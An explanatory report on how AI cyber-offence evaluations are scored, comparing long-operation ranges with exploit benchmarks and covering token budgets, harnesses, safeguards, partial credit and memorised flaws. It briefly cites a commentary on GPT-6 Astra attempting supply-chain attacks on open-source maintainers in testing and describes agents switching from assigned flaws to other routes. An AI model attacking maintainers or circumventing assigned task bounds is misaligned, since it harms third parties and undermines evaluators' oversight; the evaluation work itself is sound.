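There is good evidence that scores on the two kinds of test share a large common component. This doesn't prove that both depend on a single ability, because developers may improve several separate abilities at once. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, but height is still a poor measure of vocabulary.

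The strongest evidence against a single ability behind both kinds of test comes from GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Each finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs in AISI's later count, and Digital Watch reports almost equal scores on the expert-level puzzles, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Yet under ExploitBench's standard harness, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. Two models with the same general ability should not be that far apart, so Mythos Preview must have had some advantage that mattered a great deal for exploiting a modern browser engine but very little in a simulated company network.

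Astra's evasion result is a second exception. Irregular separates six capabilities in SOLVE+, including exploit development, planning and staying hidden, because it thinks each can improve independently. The results for Sol and Astra support this to some extent, since Astra improved on almost everything except evasion.

General ability therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of how models rank. One kind of test, run enough times, may be enough for a rough ranking. But using a model's score on long operations to predict whether it can exploit a particular type of software would be risky, as would the reverse.

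### Would human time give a common scale?

The time a person would need for each task is the obvious way to put both kinds of test on one scale, since METR and AISI already use it for time horizons. By Irregular's estimate, an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit one of the database flaws that Sol discovered. If evaluators had such an estimate for every exploit, they could plot all the results on one curve.

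AISI's results suggest that the curve would not fit well. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six narrow tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, but it finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, in only 3 of 10 runs. If the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 each time a task doubled in length, a 30% success rate at 20 hours would imply about 44% at 10 hours, and a less than 1% chance of solving six such tasks in a row. Mythos Preview solved all six repeatedly, with a much smaller token budget than it had for The Last Ones.

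The mismatch probably arises because the time a task takes a person depends on both the knowledge and the labour it requires. A 20-hour task may consist of dozens of fairly routine steps, or of one problem that a specialist can solve in that time but most other professionals would never solve. A model with the specialist's knowledge can skip much of the work on the single problem, but it still has to get through every step of the routine task.

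For specialist tasks, the measured time also depends heavily on whom the evaluator hires. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, so if only one expert in five could exploit a flaw, the measured time would be that expert's time, and the task might look no harder than a routine one of the same length. Timing both specialists and general security professionals on the same tasks would help, because a large difference between their times would indicate that a task depends more on knowledge than endurance.

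## How much do the budget and the harness change the result?

Mythos Preview had forty times as many tokens for The Last Ones as for each of AISI's narrow tasks, so those tests differed in token budget as well as length. Evaluators also decide how long a run may last, which harness the model uses, how many attempts count and whether safeguards are on. These settings can change a score even when the model stays the same, and they affect some kinds of test much more than others.

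### Token budgets

A fixed token cap makes it easier to compare models over time. If AISI had raised its 2.5-million-token limit whenever a stronger model came out, nobody could tell how much of the growth in time horizons came from better models rather than larger budgets.

Low token and turn limits make scores understate what models can do. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much higher limits, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra budget than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

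Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Single runs with the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most of the expense comes from repeating them across many tasks.

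A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 of AISI's security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Each time the human time doubled, the minimum number of tokens rose by roughly 60% to 100%. A task that takes a person an hour typically took millions of tokens, but there were large exceptions. For example, Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens.

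A low token cap reduces results most on cyber ranges. In AISI's tests, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model's completion rate would have been zero under the cap for narrow tasks.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthens the best models' estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest narrow task takes 12 hours.

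Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to just over three months. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks is close to METR's 4.2 months for software tasks, but AISI's figure would probably be lower with a larger budget, so the match is weaker evidence of a common trend than it seems.

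The benefit of a larger token budget varies by benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million. This suggests that common limits hold back security scores more than software engineering scores. It does not show that software tasks need few tokens, because the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro is already large.

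### Time and turns

ExploitGym's main tests limited time instead of tokens. Because GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 24%, Wang and colleagues also ran the six-hour tests described earlier. In those tests, Opus 4.6 stalled at about 15 successes after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours.

The measured gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depends on the time limit. Mythos Preview's successful attempts in the main tests took 55 minutes on average, while a half-hour test would have captured nearly everything Opus 4.6 could do. Opus 4.6 had enough time, since its successful attempts took 18 minutes on average and it usually worked much longer on the flaws it failed to exploit.

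A time limit also rewards speed. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 model calls per minute and Mythos Preview about 2.8. GPT-5.5 did not necessarily get twice as much done, because the amount of work in each call can vary greatly. But a model on slow servers spends part of its two hours waiting, and that waiting would not count against a token limit.

ExploitGym's two-hour limit is enough for many exploits but far too short for a hard range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so it would have failed every time under that limit.

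Limits on turns can also affect comparisons between models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber may have benefited more from the extra turns because it tends to reason longer.

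### Does the harness matter?

Each ExploitGym score measures a model together with its harness. The Claude models and GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Gemini in Google's Gemini CLI. Only Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used the same version of Claude Code with the same reasoning setting, so the harness is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference in their successes, although the instruction file may have contributed. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only about four percentage points, and the two models used different harnesses, which could account for the gap.

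Many programmers believe that products such as Claude Code and Codex get much more out of a model than METR's general-purpose harnesses do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tests this on the time-horizon tasks by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's default harnesses.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed.

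METR suggests that the two products are designed for people who check in on the work, whereas its tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more for a nonexistent user. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the products were rough, and that prompting the agents not to give up early might have moderately improved the results.

Other researchers have found much larger differences between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites one study in which six harnesses running the same models differed by up to 23.8 percentage points, and another in which five harnesses running one model differed by 27.4. Liu and Han caution that most such studies run each combination of harness and model only once, although ten identical runs on a popular coding benchmark have differed by as much as 6 points. Some harnesses may also be connected to the benchmark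 more carefully than others. In the study with the 27.4-point spread, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Liu and Han used identical reruns as a control when comparing harnesses. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, mostly on repairs to real software. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

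OpenCode was an exception with two models. With one, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached an output limit. With the other, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

Small tests make such mistakes more likely. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score on a set of 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Repeating one of the tests without changes moved the score by 0.133, or two tasks.

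METR's null result is therefore compatible with the large published spreads. On average, competent harnesses seem to differ little on software tasks, but a poor match between model and harness can lower a score by many points. METR saw smaller effects of this kind when it changed its evaluation software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the same tasks with the old software, while the other three models it compared showed no significant difference.

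The choice of harness affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across harnesses, with higher values for closer agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second value is very uncertain.

Harnesses differ more consistently in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. The paper also cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

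The choice of harness can matter much more when tokens are capped. Two harnesses may solve equally many tasks with unlimited tokens, but if one uses four times as many tokens as the other, it will reach a cap of 2.5 million much sooner. The cap would reduce success most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens in any harness.

Most of these comparisons used coding tasks, so there is less evidence about how the harness affects results on exploitation tasks and ranges. ExploitGym's agents had no specialised tools for analysing or exploiting flaws, and Wang and colleagues think such tools might improve the scores. If so, the harness could matter more for exploitation than for ordinary programming.

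Irregular deals with the problem by reporting each model's score with its best harness on FrontierCyber. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most a model can do, but luck inflates the highest of several scores. The effect is probably small. With two equally good harnesses, it would add only about one percentage point to GPT-5.6 Sol's original success rate of 10%.

The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of machine resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Success rates rose as resources increased, partly because strict memory limits can stop a program that would otherwise have finished.

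### Average success and the best of several attempts

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks five times. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while model B always solves five of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9.7 of 10, on average |
| B | 50% | 5 of 10 |

If a model's chance of success on each attempt is $p$ and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Model A has $p = 0.5$, so its chance over five attempts is $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. Extra attempts don't raise model B's score. Average success measures how reliable a model is, and scoring only the best attempt measures how much it can do at all.

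GPT-5.6 Sol was more like model B on SRE-Bench, the test of working out how finished programs behave. OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could rarely or never solve. GPT-6 Astra improved from 88.0% to 99.2%, so the extra attempts eliminated 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's.

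On long scenarios, the share a model completes at least once can be much higher than its average success rate. Irregular found that Sol completed 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once but succeeded in only 28% of attempts. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the seven it completed. Irregular later reported that Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

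If a single success earned full credit, The Last Ones would be useless for comparing the best models. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten runs, GPT-5.5 in three, and the newer version of Mythos Preview in six, yet all three would score 100%.

ExploitBench gives this kind of credit. ExploitGym allows only one attempt per flaw, so its scores are lower than they would be with retries. Combining attempts makes sense for exploitation, because an attacker can work on a private copy of the software and discard failed attempts. In a network with active defenders, a failed attempt may reveal the attacker, so the average is more informative.

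More attempts also use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget raised the average chance of at least one success from 66% to 72%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the split budget. They did not test this on security tasks. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens across ten attempts would leave 10 million for each, far below the 30 million that models needed to finish in AISI's tests.

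A single attempt can also include several submissions. With TerminalBench's large budget, letting agents revise their answers raised success by 8.4 points without feedback and by 12.4 points when they were told whether each answer was right. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant. AISI's security agents always learned whether they had reached the goal. An agent without that information might stop too soon or continue after it had succeeded.

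### Safeguards, refusals and giving up

Most of the exploitation scores above come from tests with deployment safeguards off. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters and default instructions. The filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used a single tool. In the remaining cases, the agent averaged about four successful requests to the model and never got beyond initial exploration.

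GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws without the filters, so its score with them is evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the model with the same instructions, not of how well it can write exploits. ExploitGym's instructions openly request a working attack, which is a clear trigger for the filters from the start. Ordinary software tasks contain no such request, so testing a public model with safeguards on could make it look far better at long tasks than at exploitation.

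OpenAI measured how often a model still refuses with its filters off. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced security work with the filters on and 2.0% with them off, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Nearly all of Sol's refusals therefore came from its training. OpenAI chose these requests because they were risky, and Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench shows that it does not refuse exploitation tasks in general.

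Refusals made little difference to GPT-5.4's score on ExploitGym. It refused 36 tasks, but succeeding on them at its usual rate would have added only about two exploits to its 54.

Giving up early probably matters more, at least for Claude Opus 4.7. It stopped early so often that Wang and colleagues did not use its highest reasoning setting, which they had used for Opus 4.6. This difference may also have contributed to its low score.

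Stopping early also saves money. Irregular has proposed measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Based on ExploitGym's cost estimates, this is about 440 dollars for Opus 4.7 and 1,300 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 found fewer exploits. GPT-5.5 had the lowest cost per success, at about 260 dollars, even though its average attempt cost the most of the three.

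### What a report has to state

Researchers have proposed several overlapping lists of what evaluators should disclose. AISI asks them to report their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that leaderboards require the harness version, the dataset version and the exact test environment. The results above suggest that a comparison needs at least the following information.

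| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or checkpoint, and the reasoning setting |
| Harness | Its name and version, its tools, and any instructions that only some models received |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and how many runs reached them |
| Attempts | The number per task, whether the score is an average or the best result, and what feedback the agent got |
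| Safeguards | Which filters were on, how many tasks the model refused, and how refusals counted |
| Environment | The version of the tasks, the machine's resources and the agent's access to the internet |

When evaluators disclose their budgets and harnesses, readers can see that two tests differed but usually can't correct for the difference. For example, if one model had two hours and another had 50 million tokens, there is no general way to convert one limit into the other. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. For harnesses, Liu and Han recommend publishing an identical rerun next to each comparison. Using more tasks also helps evaluators detect smaller differences. With 45 tasks, they would detect a real difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks,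 they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

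## How do task choice and scoring change which model looks stronger?

Even when two models have the same budget and equally good harnesses, how they compare depends on which tasks evaluators include and what they count as success. In ExploitGym's main tests, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, a lead of 31% for Mythos Preview. Other reasonable ways of counting shrink that lead to 8% or raise it to 114%, and GPT-5.5 is ahead on one type of software.

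### The mix of tasks

| Type of software | Flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 (20.6%) | 71 (13.7%) |
| V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 185 | 38 (20.5%) | 27 (14.6%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6.2%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| All | 898 | 157 (17.5%) | 120 (13.4%) |

Userspace programs make up 58% of the benchmark, so the overall score mostly reflects how well a model exploits them. If the three types of software counted equally, Mythos Preview would score 15.8% and GPT-5.5 would score 13.2%. Mythos Preview's relative lead would fall from 31% to 19%.

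Equal weights are no more correct than the original ones. A company that runs many customers' programs on shared Linux machines might care mostly about the kernel, while a browser maker would care about V8. But Mythos Preview leads under most plausible weightings. GPT-5.5 would lead overall only if the kernel had more than about 55% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two types.

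Mythos Preview exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 did not, and the reverse was true for 29. If the two models were equally good at these tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither model exploited the other 712 flaws. Including them does not change which model is ahead, but it makes the gap look small. Without them, the scores would be 84% and 65%, and the gap would be 20 percentage points instead of 4. The ratio between the scores would stay the same.

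The mix of flaws within each type also matters. Models exploited human-reported V8 flaws more often than those found by automated testing, probably because people tend to report more serious flaws. So two benchmarks made up entirely of V8 flaws could differ a lot in difficulty.

Evaluators can also weight tasks by the damage an exploit would do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) does this with 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. A model's score is the total simulated value it takes. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best Anthropic model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12 flaws. With this scoring, one contract that holds a lot of money can count for more than several that hold little.

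For some pairs of models, the mix of tasks could easily decide which one scores higher. In September 2026, OpenAI listed ExploitGym scores of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of about one flaw. OpenAI tested a version of the Claude model with fewer safeguards.

The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the mix of tasks within one. In OpenAI's figures, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored fairly close to Sol on ExploitBench (70% versus 78.5%) but far behind it on the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench (12.5% versus 55.9%).

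### Turning on the defences

ExploitGym's main tests ran with the target software's standard defences switched off, including V8's sandbox and protections that make a program's memory layout unpredictable. Wang and colleagues then reran the tasks each model had solved with the defences on.

| Type of software | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
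| Userspace programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences cut Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 37 flaws to 24, but increased the ratio between their success counts to more than two to one.

V8 accounts for 14 of the 24 flaws in that lead. Mythos Preview still exploited 45% of the V8 flaws it had exploited before, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was also far ahead on ExploitBench, where the V8 sandbox is always on. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead on the kernel, though the two models had only 11 successes combined.

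The drop from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of the defences. Each rerun was a single attempt, and a model that exploits a flaw 80% of the time would lose a fifth of its successes in a rerun even if nothing had changed. A less reliable model would lose more, so part of the wider relative gap could reflect reliability rather than skill at getting past defences. A second run with the defences still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

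Tests with defences on are closer to what a real attacker would face, but they provide little information about weaker models. When defences were turned on, GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54 successes, and the other four models kept none. With defences off, those four had between 4 and 15 successes each, which shows that they can sometimes write an exploit.

### Which exploits count?

ExploitGym counts a captured flag as a success only if the agent used the assigned flaw, and this rule greatly lowers some models' scores.

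| Model | Flags captured by any route | Through the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

If every captured flag counted, Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.5 by only 8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The order also changes at the bottom of the table, where GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but exploited fewer of the assigned flaws. Both numbers are too small to show which of these two models is better.

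Wang and colleagues read the records of these attempts and found that the agent usually came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one, and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and looked for another.

Counting every flag rewards an agent for reaching the goal by any means it can find, which is how real attackers and agents in a cyber range work. An agent that notices a better opening and takes it has shown initiative and some ability to discover flaws. But two agents that capture the same flag may have solved different problems, and one of them may have already known about another flaw in an old version of the software.

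Requiring models to exploit the assigned flaw gives them all the same problem. This rule is also more useful to a security team that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, because an exploit for a different flaw would not show this.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are almost level when any route to the goal counts, but Mythos Preview leads by more when they have to exploit a particular flaw. This resembles the contrast between long operations and exploitation, because the two models were also level on AISI's 32-step network until a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. The results cover only one pair of models, but they suggest that GPT-5.5 makes up for some of its disadvantage in exploitation by finding other ways to reach a goal.

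The stricter rule can understate an agent's exploitation skill, because an agent that switches to an easier flaw might have succeeded with the assigned one if it had kept trying. It may understate GPT-5.5's skill more, since GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by other routes and Mythos Preview captured 69. If both could have exploited the assigned flaw in the same share of these cases, Mythos Preview's true lead would be somewhere between 16 flaws and the 37 counted under the stricter rule.

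### Can a model judge which flaw an exploit used?

In ExploitGym, a second AI agent judges each attempt using the record of the attempt, the exploit, the description of the assigned flaw and the input that triggers that flaw. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with all the researchers' own verdicts, while the Claude Opus 4.6 judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used a different flaw.

The two judges agreed on 294 of the 313 attempts they both scored, or 94%, and people decided the other 19. The disagreements did not lean strongly in either direction, which is some evidence that neither judge was much more lenient than the other.

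Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts, and 28 cases are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad exploits it accepts runs from about 1% to 24%. At the upper end, about 21 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistaken, leaving 136, which is still more than GPT-5.5's 120. Judge errors could therefore account for a good part of the lead but are unlikely to explain all of it.

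Lee and Brumley avoided the problem in ExploitBench by building the checks into the test copy of V8, so the same exploit under the same test conditions always gets the same grade. However, their check for code execution works only on V8 and rejects some exploits that do run code. They consider ExploitGym's flags better for measuring how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution, and their own checks better for measuring how close an agent gets to attacking V8 as people use it.

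### Partial credit can reverse the order

All-or-nothing scoring is least useful when the tasks are too hard for every model. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from ten capture-the-flag challenges. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of them, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every model a zero.

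One study divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from published solutions, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. A language model summarised the record of each attempt, and a second step was used to determine which checkpoints the agent had reached. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. This method works because each challenge has only one route to the flag, so it would not work for a network like Zero Energy, which has no planned route.

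Few security benchmarks score partial progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) finds that four of the benchmarks it covers give credit for milestones or stages.

Partial credit can also change which model wins. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks with ten stages each. Model A finishes four tasks and completes two stages of each of the other six. Model B finishes one task and completes seven stages of each of the other nine. Model A leads by four to one if only finished tasks count, but Model B leads by 73 to 52 if each stage earns equal credit.

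| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 40% | 10% |
| Average share of stages completed | 52% | 73% |
| Tasks at least half completed | 40% | 100% |
| Half the credit for stages, half for finishing | 46% | 41.5% |

Model A scores four times as high as model B under the first rule, but model B scores clearly higher under the second and third. Model A is slightly ahead again under the last rule. The ranking changes only because the rules give different amounts of credit for an unfinished task.

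Which model is more dangerous depends on who is using it. An unskilled user who needs the model to do everything would get more from A. An expert who could complete the last three stages would probably prefer B. The order reverses here because B gets stuck late and A gets stuck early. If each model's chance of success were the same at every stage, the model with the higher chance would win under all four rules.

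In ExploitBench, whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 looks stronger depends on which level of exploitation is scored. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws in V8, 27 to Gemini's 23. Gemini did better at a higher level, gaining some control inside V8's sandbox on 16 flaws, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5. At a still higher level, GPT-5.5 gained access outside the sandbox on two flaws, while Gemini never did.

The models' ranking at that level also depends on the harness. In a second set of tests, Lee and Brumley used the harness to send the agents reminders, such as to continue if they stopped early. GPT-5.5's count rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini's fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs.

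With the reminders, Mythos Preview had more partial successes but fewer full ones. It got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but ran its own code on 16, down from 18. Both changes are small enough that chance may have played a part. One reminder asked agents that had submitted nothing for fifty turns to submit what they had for credit. An agent's partial score therefore depends to some extent on how often it submits unfinished work.

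Evaluators also have to turn ExploitBench's 16 capabilities into a single number. Epoch AI plots the average fraction of capabilities that a model shows across its attempts, while OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw as soon as the model runs its own code. Since a run ends at that point, an agent that got there after showing 12 of the 16 capabilities would score 75% under a plain count and 100% under OpenAI's rule. A plain count also gives an agent 2 of the 16, or 12.5%, just for reaching code that the patch points out, and counting steps on The Last Ones has the same weakness.

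*Messier* (2026) found that partial credit raised agents' scores substantially but barely changed their order. It rescored the same runs from three benchmarks of general agent work, giving credit for each check an agent passed. The rank correlation between the original and partial-credit scores was between 0.975 and 1.000. None of the three benchmarks tests exploitation, where models may get stuck at more varied points.

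Rankings are most likely to reverse between models with close scores. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on banking tasks. Two AI judges each graded the multi-turn tasks, and a Claude Opus model completed the most under both. With partial credit, it led under one judge, but a Gemini model led under the other by 0.571 to 0.566, which is effectively a tie on 25 tasks.

### What happens above and below the pass mark?

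Pass-or-fail scoring hides differences among results that pass and among results that fail. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that GSO, a benchmark in which agents make software faster, gives no credit for a correct change that falls short of the reference speed. An agent that nearly matches the reference therefore scores the same as one that achieves nothing.

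Pass/fail scoring hides differences among agents that clear the pass mark, which can make a benchmark look saturated. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored results from ALE-Bench, whose tasks have contest scores. The ten best agents differ on those scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Dong and colleagues argue that a harder pass mark would only move the problem to higher scores, and that benchmarks should give graded credit instead.

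Their argument applies less well to exploitation, where running code on the target is a real threshold rather than an arbitrary one. But exploits that reach it still vary in quality. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw for which Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. ExploitGym would give both the same credit if they captured the flag. ExploitBench gives no credit to an exploit that fails any of its three repeat tests, but it does not distinguish between exploits that pass all three.

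### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

Comparing a model's ability to complete long tasks with its ability to exploit vulnerabilities is harder than comparing two models on one benchmark. The Last Ones and ExploitGym differ in their software, budgets, number of attempts and rules for partial credit. Any of these differences could make a model look better at one ability than the other.

A fairer test would use the same flaws to measure both exploitation and long autonomous work. In the first part, the agent would exploit each flaw separately. In the second, it would carry out a long operation in a network containing those flaws, using working exploits supplied by the evaluators, so success would depend mainly on planning and persistence. In the third, it would carry out the operation and develop the exploits itself. A model that did well on the first two parts and badly on the third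 would have trouble combining the two abilities, which separate benchmarks cannot show.

All three parts would need the same version of the model, harness, instructions, safeguards and defences, and the same scoring rule. Partial credit and full completion measure different things, so it would be best to publish both for every part.

It would be fairer to give each part a budget large enough that few runs reach the limit than to give every part the same budget, because a long operation needs more tokens than a single exploit. Limits can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the newer version of ExploitBench to the 300-turn limit, and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's 39% is about seven times Sol's lower score, but only about three and a half times the higher one.

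Lee and Brumley prefer limiting turns to limiting time, because a time limit penalises models on slow servers. As evidence, they cite an eightfold difference in the number of turns models took within ExploitGym's two-hour limit. That figure is misleading because the model with the fewest turns, Opus 4.7, usually gave up long before time ran out. Without Opus 4.7, the difference is about two and a half times. A turn limit is also biased, because some models do much more reasoning in each turn than others.

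Each part would also need repeated runs. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a study in which several agents each attempted the same attack scenario 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. If an evaluator ran the best and worst of those agents only once each, the best would have a 36% chance of not outscoring the worst.

Evaluators of long software tasks must also decide which runs to accept. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured result depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. A fair comparison would apply the same checks to long software tasks and vulnerability exploitation tasks.

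Ideally, one evaluator would run every model. Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues record that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The file may have made little difference, but nobody has published a run without it.

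## How do testers rule out memorised answers and shortcuts?

A model can pass a test without the skill that evaluators want to measure. It may have seen the answer during training, or it may reach the goal by a route that the evaluators did not intend or had forbidden. Either can make the model look better at exploitation or long tasks than it is.

### Remembered flaws

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and Epoch AI notes that each already has a patch, so a model trained on recent internet text may have read about them. OpenAI therefore suspects that GPT-6 Astra's 100% score is inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its own code.

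Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary from a security company, calls this impressive but "weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem". An attacker could still use a remembered flaw if the target had not been updated, but the run is poor evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

This case was easy to recognise because Astra used a different flaw from the assigned one. If a model remembers the assigned flaw and writes the exploit, the record may look much like that of a run in which it worked everything out.

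OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's *knowledge cutoff* (the date its training data ends). Astra scored 39.0% on these flaws in OpenAI's launch table but 31.5% in an appendix added to the system card on 22 September, perhaps because the settings differed. The appendix also covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models of the same generation.

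| Model | ExploitBench | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% or 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
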